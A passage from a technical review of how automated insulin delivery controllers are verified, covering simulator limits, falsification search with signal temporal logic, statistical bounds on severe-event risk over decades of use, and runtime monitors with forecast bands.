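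They attribute the gap to a different set of virtual patients and to settings they could not recover from the earlier work. The first explanation is plausible, because in their results the median was 74% for virtual children and 94% for virtual adults. A population with more adults would score higher even with the same software. The gap of ten percentage points is nearly as large as the average benefit of AID in the meta-analysis of 65 trials, so a single time-in-range figure from a simulator means little unless the same virtual patients were also simulated on the alternative treatment.

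The simulated wearers also treat low glucose reliably. Whenever measured glucose falls below 65 mg/dL, day or night, the virtual patient receives 16 grams of sugar, whereas a real wearer can sleep through an alarm. The prompt sugar may be part of the reason median time below 54 mg/dL was zero in all three age groups.

Simulators can include faults and user errors if someone specifies them. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* (Elleri, Dunger and Hovorka, 2011) describes a simulator at Cambridge that runs tests with lost sensor data, large calibration errors, communication failures, unannounced meals and wrong carbohydrate counts. Simulations can also include real hardware. In one study that Colmegna and colleagues summarise, the controller ran on a small portable computer connected to a simulated patient, so the researchers could measure the computer's computing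 time, temperature and energy use as well as glucose. In each of these tests, however, a person chose the scenarios in advance.

### Searching for a failure

Falsification automates part of that choice by searching simulations for a run that violates a stated property. The search has three steps.

Engineers first write the property in a formal language such as signal temporal logic (STL), which describes how measured signals may behave over time. One such property is "from minute 100 to minute 700, glucose is always at least 70 mg/dL".

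The program then simulates one night and computes how narrowly the run satisfies the property. Researchers call this margin robustness. For the example, it is

ρ = the minimum over t of (G(t) − 70)

A run whose lowest glucose is 75 has a margin of 5, while one that drops to 62 has a margin of −8 and violates the property. To compute the margin for a longer condition, such as "glucose never stays at or below 70 for 150 minutes", the program takes the highest glucose in each 150-minute window, subtracts 70, and keeps the smallest result.

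In the last step, an optimisation program changes the meals, doses and sensor errors to make the margin smaller, then simulates again. Simulated annealing does this by making small changes and sometimes accepting a worse result so that it doesn't get stuck. The cross-entropy method draws many sets of inputs, keeps the best sets and draws new ones close to those. The search stops when the margin becomes negative or the time runs out.

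*Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas* (Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues, 2015) tested an overnight PID controller in simulation with a search tool called S-Taliro. The search varied about 130 inputs, most of them individual sensor errors of up to 20 mg/dL. Within five seconds it found a night on which glucose reached 472 mg/dL, and within three seconds a night on which glucose was above 240 mg/dL for more than three hours. It also found that the controller sometimes delivered insulin while glucose was below 90 mg/dL.

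The search ran for nearly an hour without finding a low, and the lowest glucose in any run was about 75 mg/dL. This result may be less reassuring than it looks, because the ranges that the researchers gave the search could explain it. They allowed at most 0.01 units of meal insulin per gram of carbohydrate, so a 150-gram dinner would come with at most 1.5 units. A person who needs one unit per 10 grams would take 15. If the 0.01 figure is correct, the search could cause a high with plenty of food without enough insulin to cover it, but had very little insulin to cause a low. The figure could be a misprint, although Kushner and colleagues repeat it in their review.

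### Ten properties of a tested controller

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues applied the method to a more advanced controller, using its actual code, which is about 900 lines long. The controller predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead with a Kalman filter, which combines noisy readings with an estimate of how fast glucose is changing. It stops the pump when predicted glucose is 80 mg/dL or lower and gives extra insulin when predicted glucose is 150 mg/dL or higher. Other rules limit how long the pump can stay off.

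Each run covered a dinner, a snack and a night. Dinner had 60 to 150 grams of carbohydrate, and the meal dose could be up to 20 minutes early or late. For some properties, the researchers also simulated the same night with the controller off. This comparison is impossible in a clinical trial because nobody can return a person to exactly the same state and repeat the night. The search looked for the following events:

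| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| Background insulin resumes at or below 70 mg/dL, although the pump could stay off | found |
| Extra insulin at or below 80 | not found in 750 runs; the closest was at about 90 |
| Extra insulin, then pump off within 30 minutes | found |
| Pump off for less than 70% of the time spent low | found; less than 50% in the worst run |
| Pump off at or above 300 | found, at about 400 |
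| Above 180 for more than 70% of the run | found; almost 95% |
| Above 300 for more than 3 hours | found |
| Low with the controller, always above 80 without it | found |
| Above 300 with the controller, always below 180 without it | not found in about 700 runs |
| Time in range with the controller less than 70% of that without it | found |

Sensor error was the most important cause. In the run that violated the first property, errors in the readings raised the predicted glucose, so the controller resumed insulin for a person whose glucose was already low. The researchers suggest either of two simple changes, making the filter less sensitive to noise or requiring a minimum glucose reading before delivery resumes.

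The eight violations differ in seriousness. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues point out that extra insulin followed by a quick shutoff is not a safety failure. The long period of high glucose came mostly from a meal dose that was too small. The episode of low glucose that occurred only with the controller on is more worrying because the device made that night worse.

The search doesn't show how often any of this would happen. It allowed any sensor error of up to 20 mg/dL at each reading, so one reading could be 20 too low and the next, five minutes later, 20 too high. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues say they lack the information to judge how likely the violations are in realistic use, and they want likelihood scores before anyone decides which to fix. Their patient model also left out the hormones that raise glucose during a low, so the simulated lows may be too deep.

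### Why finding no violation is not a proof

A falsifier can answer only "violated" or "unknown", and the answer for the 750 runs without extra insulin below 80 mg/dL is "unknown". If one in 1,000 possible nights would violate the property and the search drew nights at random, the chance of finding no violation in 750 runs would be 0.999^750, or about 47%.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that simulated annealing, a form of guided search, was less effective than random draws. A guided search should do better, and they suspect that the large number of inputs explains why it did not. They therefore used random draws, and used the margin only to show which runs came closest to failure.

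Random draws also miss a common sensor fault, in which a badly calibrated sensor reads too high for hours. If the search draws each error independently between −20 and 20 mg/dL, a single reading has a one in four chance of being more than 10 too high. The chance of twelve such readings in a row, an hour's worth, is about 1 in 17 million. In runs of 120 readings, fewer than one in 150,000 would contain such an hour. The search therefore almost never tests a steady error, though it often tests large jumps between readings that real sensors rarely produce. Modelling sensor error as a constant offset, a slow drift and a little noise would fix much of this and leave fewer inputs to search.

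More computing power helps only to a point. Kushner and colleagues describe a "simulation explosion", in which a more realistic model makes each simulation slower and creates more kinds of behaviour to explore. No search can find a violation that depends on something outside the model. S-Taliro could have searched for a year without finding the hard run after dinner, because the patient equations don't include exercise.

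### Simulated and clinical results

The evidence that simulated patients resemble real ones comes mainly from comparing glucose curves. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that the daily curves of the 2017 version closely match real sensor data. A good simulator needs this match, but it isn't enough for testing a new controller, which changes when insulin arrives. The model must also correctly predict how glucose responds to insulin patterns that the original data may not contain.

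Testing one controller both in the simulator and in people is more informative. Colmegna and colleagues adapted a controller for pregnancy, tested it in simulation, and then ran a 48-hour pilot study in eight pregnant women, which they present as support for the simulated findings. The pilot may well show that the settings are workable, but 16 person-days of data cannot show whether a virtual adult is a good substitute for a woman whose insulin need changes over nine months.

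An earlier version of the controller in the falsification study, which only stopped the pump, went through a home trial with 45 patients. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report that users spent more time in range. The search later found violations in the extended version, but the two results don't conflict. A trial measures how people do on the nights that happen to occur, while falsification looks for the worst night that the inputs allow. Neither method shows how often bad nights would occur over ten years.

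Some of the remaining difference between results in simulators and results in people is probably unavoidable. Colmegna and colleagues accept that there is always a gap, and say this is why one promising dosing algorithm still needs clinical evaluation.

### Learned controllers and unfamiliar patients

The gap matters more for a reinforcement-learning controller trained in a simulator, because it can come to rely on regularities that exist only in the program. If a meal has the same effect at every hour of the simulated day, training won't teach the controller to be cautious at breakfast, and a test in the same simulator won't reveal that failure.

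*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* describes a typical setup for such work. The researchers tested a controller based on reinforcement learning in a Python simulator, using one model of pump and one model of sensor. They included the simulator's ten virtual adults and ten virtual children, but not its ten adolescents. A harder test would use patients the controller had not encountered before, and the hardest would use patients who change during the run, for example by needing twice as much insulin after a month.

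This test is still needed if the system has a safety limiter, which blocks or reduces risky doses. A limiter that screens doses using predicted glucose, like the program in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also needs correct predictions for the new patient. If the limiter and the controller were trained on the same virtual patients, both may make errors for the same people.

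### Can a record of habits supply the missing cases?

Ngabonziza and colleagues respond to these gaps by building the simulation around one wearer. They model the wearer's activities as a Markov chain, which engineers use to select sequences of meals, doses and exercise to simulate, because testing every possible sequence would take too long.

If a year's record contains 1,100 meals and the wearer exercised hard straight after two of them, the chain gives hard exercise after a meal a probability of about 0.2%. A simulation of 1,000 days with three meals each would include it five or six times. That is enough to reveal the danger, and it takes much less computation than trying every sequence.

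But if the wearer has never exercised after a meal, the estimated probability of that sequence is zero, and the chain will never produce it, however many years it simulates. The wearer may still start doing so, for example after joining a football team. Engineers can assign a small probability to everything that has not happened yet, but that number is their guess.

Using the device also changes people's habits. Participants in the CLOuD trial announced fewer meals as the years passed, so a chain fitted to the first year would have simulated far too many announcements in the fourth. Kushner and colleagues call modelling such changes an important unmet challenge.

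Another limit of a simple chain is that the next activity depends only on the present one. Low blood glucose at night may result from a combination of an afternoon run, a small dinner and a normal dose at bedtime. A chain can take more past activities into account, but it then needs far more data. With six kinds of activity, there are 216 possible sequences of the last three. A year with ten recorded activities a day would give about 17 examples of each sequence on average, and few or none of the unusual ones.

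The wearer also reacts to glucose, and a chain of activities does not represent those reactions. Kovatchev (2012), in *Diabetes Technology*, describes an older behavioural model with probabilities for whether a person notices a change in the body, how they judge it, and what they decide to do. That approach could represent a wearer who fails to notice low glucose or eats too much after it, but it would need more information than a pump's record of meals and doses contains.

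The proposed expert rules address the problem of zero probabilities. An expert might write the rule "hard exercise within 30 minutes of a meal", and the wearer's data would show whether this is common or rare for them. The search would then favour rare rules. This should work well for dangers that clinicians already know. The rules can't cover cases that no expert has thought of, and some of those will occur over decades of use.

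### Models that follow one body

The other half of their proposal, which they call model mining, refits the patient equations to the wearer's data. A simulation could then include a rise in insulin sensitivity that a fixed virtual patient would not show.

But several sets of values can fit the same data equally well. Suppose a wearer always takes one unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate, and glucose returns to its starting level after every meal. In one model, each gram raises glucose by 4 mg/dL and each unit lowers it by 40, so a 60-gram meal adds 240 and its six units remove 240. In another model, each gram adds 5 and each unit removes 50, so the same meal adds 300 and its insulin removes 300. Both models fit every meal this person has eaten, whatever its size.

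The two models disagree when the wearer takes insulin without food. From 160 mg/dL, a two-unit correction lowers glucose to 80 in the first model and to 60 in the second, which is hypoglycaemia. An engineer who simulated only the first model would call the dose safe. Correction doses in the record and the timing of each rise and fall help to tell the models apart, but sensor noise and wrong carbohydrate entries make this harder. It is safer to keep every set of values that fits reasonably well and test the controller on all of them.

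Re-fitting also describes the recent past. It can show that a teenager's insulin need rose last month, but engineers still have to make assumptions about next year. They could simulate several possible futures, such as insulin need doubling during puberty or falling sharply after a course of steroids.

A model fitted to one person and kept up to date with that person's data is often called a digital twin. Resalat and colleagues checked their exercise simulator by building virtual twins of 20 real people and comparing the time each twin and each person spent in the target range. According to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, data from 20 patients were also used to generate the virtual population. These appear to be the same 20 people, in which case the check shows that the model can reproduce results for people whose data were used to build it.

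A twin can also match a person's time in range while getting the timing wrong. If the twin's glucose goes low at 3 a.m. and the person's goes low at 3 p.m., their totals can be identical, but a controller would need to act at different times to protect them. For use over years, a better test would fit the twin to one month of data, leave it unchanged, and compare its predictions hour by hour with the same person's glucose six months later. Repeating this with longer gaps would show how quickly the twin goes out of date and how often it needs new data.

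## How much failure-free testing would bound the risk over decades?

Engineers can learn how often dangerous nights occur only from real use, and they need a great deal of it for a device that people wear for decades.

### A small chance, three million times

An AID system's 105,120 dosing decisions a year add up to about 3.15 million in 30 years. Suppose each decision has the same small chance p of causing serious harm, whatever happened before. The chance that n decisions all go well is then (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one harmful decision is

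1 − (1 − p)^n

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use this formula for programs that run repeatedly on new inputs. When p is small, the result is almost exactly 1 − e^(−np). If p is one in ten million, a wearer has about a 1% chance of harm in the first year and a 27% chance over 30 years. This is the arithmetic behind the warning by Ngabonziza and colleagues about corner cases. To keep the 30-year chance at 1%, p would have to be about one in 314 million.

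Counting severe events per patient-year is more practical than counting single decisions. One five-minute dose seldom does harm by itself, and a sensor that reads too high distorts every dose for hours, so neighbouring decisions are not independent. A patient-year is one person using the system for a year, or two people using it for six months each. A severe event is either low blood sugar that requires another person's help or ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid when the body has too little insulin. A 1% chance of a severe event over 30 years corresponds to one event in about 3,000 patient-years.

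The 1% target is only an example, and not a very strict one, since about 10,000 in a million wearers could still have a severe event over 30 years. But severe events also happen with ordinary insulin treatment, so a target this low makes sense only for events that the device causes.

### The rule of three

Suppose a trial records no severe event in T patient-years. If the true rate is λ events per patient-year, the chance of such a clean result is e^(−λT). The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

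e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3 / T

If 100 people use a system for six months without a severe event, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/50, or 0.06, events per patient-year. At that rate, a wearer would expect 1.8 events in 30 years and would have an 83% chance of at least one. To bring the upper bound on the 30-year chance down to 1%, the trial would need about 9,000 patient-years without an event, or about 14,000 if one event occurred.

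The 83% is based on an upper bound, not a forecast. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, if the true rate were above a 95% bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the trial would have been at most 5%. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial can't show that.

The rule also assumes a constant rate and independent events. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the conclusions significantly. In a trial, events may cluster in a few people. Suppose one wearer in 100 has ten severe events a year and the others have none. The average rate is 0.1 a year, well above the bound of 0.06, yet a trial of 100 people has a 37% chance of including no such wearer. The risk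 of being misled is then at least 37%, rather than the supposed 5%.

### How the trials compare

AID trials are far smaller than this. Haidar, Legault and colleagues (2021) tested a system in 36 adults for 12 days each, or about 1.2 patient-years in total (*Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*). They reported no severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, and they describe the longer trials by other groups as lasting three to six months.

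The table shows how tightly different amounts of use would bound the risk if nobody had a severe event. Only the first row describes an actual event-free result.

| Use without a severe event | Patient-years | Upper bound, events per year | 30-year chance still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 adults for 12 days (Haidar and colleagues) | 1.2 | 2.5 | almost 100% |
| 100 people for six months | 50 | 0.06 | 83% |
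| 300 people for a year | 300 | 0.01 | 26% |
| 3,623 people for six months | 1,812 | 0.0017 | 5% |
| 18,000 people for six months | 9,000 | 0.00033 | 1% |
| 100,000 people for a year | 100,000 | 0.00003 | 0.1% |

The 3,623 people are the participants in the meta-analysis that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite. They probably spent much less than 1,812 patient-years on AID, because many trials lasted days or weeks and some participants were in comparison groups. The trials also tested different systems, so their combined total provides little evidence about any one system.

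The trials measure glucose control, so this isn't a fault in them. Haidar and colleagues chose 36 participants because that was enough to detect a 15-point improvement in time in range. But the choice of participants can make severe events look rarer than they are in ordinary use. The trial excluded pregnant women, people with a recent severe low or recent ketoacidosis, and people with significant kidney, nerve or eye disease. The researchers had also tuned the algorithm to dose less aggressively than earlier versions. They note that remote monitoring in some other studies can understate hypoglycaemia, because staff step in before a low becomes serious.

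### The ultra-reliability argument

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy until its first failure would take about 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much. For one program they analysed, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years.

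They call a failure rate below one per ten million hours "ultrareliable". A 1% chance of failure over 30 years is about 0.4 failures per ten million hours, so even this modest target for an insulin system falls in that range.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for a time t₀ without failure. The chance that it survives a further time t is

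t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so it has an even chance of lasting as long again. After 50 event-free patient-years, one wearer's chance of getting through 30 years without an event would be 50 / 80, or 62.5%. The chance of an event is then 37.5%, which is less alarming than the upper bound of 83% but hardly reassuring. Lowering it to 1% takes 2,970 event-free patient-years. That is a third of what the rule of three requires, because the formula averages over possible rates instead of guarding against a high one.

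Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. They rule it out for flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second, but the exception suits an insulin controller that acts every five minutes. At the simulation speed Schmitzer and colleagues reported, 100 desktop computers could run 9,000 patient-years in about five weeks.

Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but add that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the method for judging whether each result is correct. For AID, that equipment includes the virtual patient. Engineers could learn a good deal about the software from nine thousand simulated years without a severe low, but little about people who exercise, fall ill and grow older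 in ways the simulator leaves out.

### Starting from prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before anyone uses it. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a full probability distribution over possible failure rates, which nobody can justify in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only a few defensible statements and then uses the least favourable distribution consistent with them.

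Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, give an example from self-driving cars. A self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more deaths per mile than the average US driver. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than the average driver needs only 69 million such miles.

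The same calculation works for insulin delivery. Let L be the highest acceptable rate, about 0.000335 events per patient-year for the 1% target. The assessor is 90% confident that the true rate is at most L / 100. In the worst case, the other 10% of belief sits just above L, where testing has the most trouble exposing it. The odds in favour of the system start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, so the evidence must multiply them by 19 / 9, or about 2.1. T event-free patient-years multiply the odds by e^(0.99 · L · T). This gives

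0.99 · L · T = ln(19 / 9) ≈ 0.75, so T ≈ 2,250 patient-years

instead of 9,000. That is a large saving, but the assessor has to be 90% confident beforehand that the device causes no more than one severe event in about 300,000 patient-years. A proof that the software commands no insulin at low readings would support such a belief about one kind of software fault. It would not support it for a meal dose followed by a hard run.

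Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on the fraction of similar systems, with similar verification, that later turned out to be free of safety faults. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting such evidence, for example on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

A small doubt about the prior can account for most of the estimated risk. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a case in which the assessment before service was badly wrong. Strigini (2025) supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, but the other 10% have one on one flight in a hundred. A passenger on a new type then faces a risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the types that the certifiers misjudged.

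Bishop and colleagues therefore aim to show only that a fleet will probably have no accident over a limited period, such as the next year. Safe operation during that period then justifies a longer period or a larger fleet. This approach suits a staged release of a new insulin controller because each stage needs to provide only enough evidence to justify the next, but it doesn't assure the first wearers of safety over 30 years.

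### What everyday use adds

Patient-years accumulate quickly once a system is on sale. The study of 100,000 MiniMed 780G users covered up to 100,000 patient-years in about a year, more than ten times what the 1% target requires. Use on this scale can expose rare faults that a trial would probably miss. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A 50-patient-year trial would have a 1% chance of encountering such a fault, while 100,000 wearers would encounter it about 20 times a year.

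Somebody also has to notice and record the event. Sensor uploads show time in range, but not whether a person with low glucose needed an ambulance. They also leave out people who have stopped sending data, as some users in the Loop study did, and a severe low is a plausible reason to stop.

Regulators also collect reports of injuries and malfunctions, which can reveal a new kind of failure that no trial was large enough to find. They are much weaker evidence of how often it happens, because many events go unreported. If each event has a probability q of reaching the database, an absence of reports over T patient-years gives a bound of

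3 / (q · T)

If only 5% of failures are reported, 100,000 patient-years without a reported failure count as only 5,000, and the upper bound on a patient's 30-year risk of failure rises from 0.1% to 1.8%. In practice, the reporting rate q is unknown and may change after publicity about a fault.

The reports may also lack a denominator, the number of patient-years they cover. Twenty reports from 10,000 patient-years is a rate a hundred times higher than twenty from a million. Without the denominator, a rise in reports may just mean that more people have bought the device. Sales figures are a poor substitute because some buyers stop using the device or turn off automatic mode.

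Missing detail in failure records is a further problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that records that count a car's failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A medical report that lists only "low glucose" leaves a similar gap, because the cause may have been the algorithm, the sensor or a meal that the wearer announced and didn't eat. To decide whether the device was to blame, an investigator has to work out how glucose would have changed with a different dose, which again depends on a model of the patient.

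### What drift does to the bound

The rule of three counts all patient-years equally, so testing 9,000 people for one year gives the same bound as testing 300 people for 30 years. This equivalence holds only if the event rate stays constant. If 300 people each used the system for 30 years without an event, the rule would bound the 30-year risk at 3 / 300, or 1%, even if the rate had changed during that time. But the test would take 30 years, and by then the device would no longer be sold.

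Testing the 9,000 people takes only a year, but the result covers only the first year of use. If the yearly failure rate then grew by 10% a year, the same failure-free result would allow a 30-year chance of failure of about 5.4% instead of 1%. Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that when the failure rate changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each period of interest, which takes even more testing.

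Drift therefore loosens the bound even if no severe event has occurred. Patient-years from before a change remain true records of the earlier patients and devices, but they no longer count in full as evidence about the present ones. If each old patient-year is worth a fraction w of a new one, the bound becomes

3 / (T_new + w · T_old)

Choosing w is difficult. Assessors often set it to 1, which reuses all the old evidence, or to 0, which discards it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise both choices and calculate an intermediate value for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so w is roughly 0.12. At that value, 9,000 old patient-years would count as 1,080 and would allow a 30-year chance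 of failure of 8%. This is only an illustration, because w depends on their assumptions and the benefit of more old evidence levels off.

Their example also assumes 90% confidence that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving. An assessor can defend this with weather records, but the equivalent claim is hard to defend for an adolescent whose insulin need is rising and who announces fewer meals each year, or for a woman who becomes pregnant. The new conditions may well be worse for these wearers, so the calculation does not justify carrying over even 12% of the old evidence.

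Some of the missing evidence can come from today's pregnant or older wearers, who already use the current device in conditions that a younger wearer may not reach for decades. They can show less about the effects of long use itself, such as the habits of someone who has relied on automation since childhood, because few people have used these systems for that long.

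## What can runtime monitoring detect, and is there time to act?

A runtime monitor partly avoids the problem of outdated evidence because it checks the current wearer's readings and doses as they arrive. This helps only if its warnings come early enough to act on and the wearer hasn't learned to ignore them.

### Turning glucose limits into checks

Falsification tools search simulations for violations of properties written in signal temporal logic (STL), such as glucose staying at or above 70 mg/dL for the next two hours. A monitor can check the same properties on a real person.

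A simulation provides the full two-hour record, but a monitor has to evaluate the record while it is still incomplete. If the lowest reading in the first hour is 77, the final margin (the lowest reading minus 70) can't exceed 7 and may still become negative. The monitor therefore tracks the range of possible margins and reports a result once the whole range is above or below zero. It can report a violation at the first reading below 70, but it can't confirm that the property holds until the two hours are over.

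A common medical target allows less than 4% of the day below 70, or just under an hour, and this time may come in several short episodes. Standard STL has no way to add up separate episodes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add an operator that does. In their notation, C with an interval I and a duration τ is true if a condition holds for at least τ in total during I. The 4% limit is then

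not C (G < 70), with I = 24 hours and τ = 4% of 24 hours

With 288 readings a day, 4% is 11.52 readings, so the twelfth low reading breaks the limit. The margin is the day's twelfth-lowest reading minus 70.

This margin does not measure how low the other eleven readings were. Someone could spend 55 minutes at 40 mg/dL, which is a medical emergency, and still pass if all the remaining readings were above 70. A monitor needs a second property for severe lows, such as "glucose never falls below 54".

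Violations of cumulative limits are also detected late. In one simulated day from the same work, glucose was above 180 mg/dL for 170, 130 and 80 minutes, against a total limit of 360 minutes. The monitor could report the violation only at about 20:55, during the third episode. Such limits are better suited to showing, over weeks or months, whether the treatment still works for the individual patient.

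### Warnings before a hazard

A monitor can warn earlier if it judges the controller's commands instead of waiting for glucose to change. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, wrote twelve rules about which commands are unsafe in which situations. In outline, one group of rules requires that

if glucose is below target and falling, and insulin on board exceeds β, do not increase insulin

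The researchers based the form of the rules on medical knowledge and learned thresholds such as β from simulations. They injected faults into the controller, for example by setting its glucose value to the maximum, and fitted the thresholds to the runs that ended in a hazard. They defined a hazard as an hour of readings whose combined risk score was high and still rising.

Tests of the monitor used 20 virtual patients over about 12 hours, without meals or exercise. Hazards occurred about three hours after a fault on average, and the monitor raised its alert about two hours before the hazard. When an alert also triggered a correction (no insulin for a predicted low, a fixed maximum dose for a predicted high), this prevented 54% of the hazards and caused eight new ones. A decision tree, a standard machine-learning method, warned earlier but prevented only 40.3% and caused 227 new hazards, because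 its many false alarms led to unnecessary corrections.

The thresholds also depended on the patient. When Zhou and colleagues tested three virtual patients, the miss rate was at most 2% with thresholds learned from the same patient, but rose to between 21% and 28% with thresholds learned from other patients. This matters for long-term use because an adolescent whose insulin need has doubled may differ from their earlier self as much as two patients differ from each other. If so, a monitor fitted at the start would need refitting, as the controller does.

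*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, concentrates on the correction. It predicts glucose and insulin on board with a neural network that is penalised during training for physiologically unrealistic changes. The time until the first predicted unsafe state is the "mitigation deadline", and a planning algorithm looks for a sequence of doses that brings glucose back to target before then. In simulation, this method prevented 92.8% of hazards and caused no new ones, compared with 50.9% prevented by rules alone and 52.7% by a purely data-driven method. Both projects studied controller faults, but a wearer can also end up with too much insulin in other ways.

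Forecasts for ordinary days have to allow for meals and other human behaviour. In *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to forecast the next 30 minutes for 30 virtual patients. They ran each forecast 30 times, randomly switching off different network connections each time. The spread of the results gives a band of likely glucose values, and the monitor computes how far each edge of the band is above or below a safety limit. If the limit is 70 mg/dL and the band half an hour ahead runs from 60 to 80, the margin is between −10 and +10, so a low is possible but not certain. A band from 40 to 65 gives a margin of −30 to −5, so a low is expected even at the top of the band.

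They compared this monitor with one that checked only the average forecast. The table gives the average warning time before low glucose and the F1 score, which accounts for both false and missed alarms and is 1 for a perfect monitor.

| Virtual patients | Warning, average forecast | Warning, whole band | F1, average forecast | F1, whole band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.6 min | 23.9 min | 0.54 | 0.96 |
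| Adolescents | 4.2 min | 24.9 min | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Children | 3.9 min | 13.1 min | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The gain in warning time is large, though for adolescents it came with a lower F1 score, possibly because the band produced more unnecessary warnings. Dong and colleagues also let the monitor adjust a simple controller that gives insulin at a constant background rate, plus a dose for each meal. Over seven simulated days, the children's time below 70 fell from 29.4% to 19.3%, which is still more than four and a half hours a day. The comparison doesn't show what the monitor would add to a controller that already adjusts its background rate.

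### What a warning leaves time for

Insulin acts slowly compared with the lead time of these warnings. Suppose a wearer receives one unit of background insulin an hour, and each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. If the pump stops 24 minutes before a predicted low, it withholds 0.4 units by the time the low arrives, which would eventually keep glucose 16 mg/dL higher. But most of this benefit comes after the low has begun, while a meal dose given an hour ago is already near its peak effect.

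Two hours' warning is much more useful because the pump can then withhold two units of insulin, which would have lowered glucose by 80 mg/dL, and a good part of the benefit comes in time. Even so, Zhou and colleagues say they could prevent fewer hazards because they had only an insulin pump. Their long warnings also came from controller faults that built up slowly in people who were neither eating nor exercising. A hard run after a meal can lower glucose much faster, and a half-hour forecast can warn of that drop at most half an hour ahead.

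When glucose drops to a low level quickly, the remaining treatment is sugar, which acts sooner than stopping the pump. If each gram raises glucose by 4 mg/dL, as in the earlier meal example, 16 grams add 64 mg/dL.

Some evidence suggests that people act on early alerts. In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) gave six students with type 1 diabetes an app that fits a straight line to the last 20 minutes of glucose readings, extends it by 15 minutes, and alerts the user if the line reaches the low range. The students already had their sensors' own alarms. Over two months, their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, and it fell for all six. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from the students paying more attention to their glucose during the study.

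One participant lost the alerts on a canoeing trip because the alert app needed an internet connection. The developers then moved the alerts into the main app on the phone. They also let participants choose their own alert threshold and how often an alert repeats, and five of the six changed the settings.

### Forecast bands with a coverage guarantee

A neural network's band may be too narrow, with no guarantee that 95% of later readings will fall inside a "95%" band. Conformal prediction provides such a guarantee for any predictor, even an inaccurate one. Dong and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lindemann and others that used it for STL monitoring.

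The method starts with past forecasts that played no part in training. For each one, it records the error |G − Ĝ|, the gap between actual and predicted glucose, and sorts the errors by size. With 999 errors, the 950th smallest becomes the half-width q of the band, and

P(Ĝ − q ≤ G ≤ Ĝ + q) ≥ 95%

This works because the next error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and 950 of those places are inside the band. A poor predictor has larger errors and so gets a wider band, but the coverage is the same.

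The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the old and new errors were equally likely to occur in any order. Glucose forecast errors don't meet this condition even within a day, because one bad forecast tends to follow another, and they depart further from it over years. Suppose the errors at first followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL, which gives a 95% band of about ±29 mg/dL. If the wearer's insulin sensitivity changes and the standard deviation rises to 22.5 mg/dL, the same band covers only 81% of readings, although the display still shows 95%.

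The guarantee also holds only on average over all situations. The French adults described earlier spent 1.2% of their time below 70 mg/dL, so a band could miss every one of those readings and still cover more than 95% overall. Engineers can calibrate a separate band for forecasts close to the lower limit, but they then have far fewer past errors to calibrate it with.

Adaptive versions adjust the band as the data change. Let α be the permitted miss rate used for the next band, starting at 0.05. After each outcome, a typical version updates it:

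α(next) = α + 0.01 · (0.05 − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if glucose fell outside the band and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α by 0.0095 and widens the next band, and a hit raises α by 0.0005 and narrows it slightly. After T forecasts, the share of misses is within 96/T of 5%, whatever the patient's body has done in the meantime.

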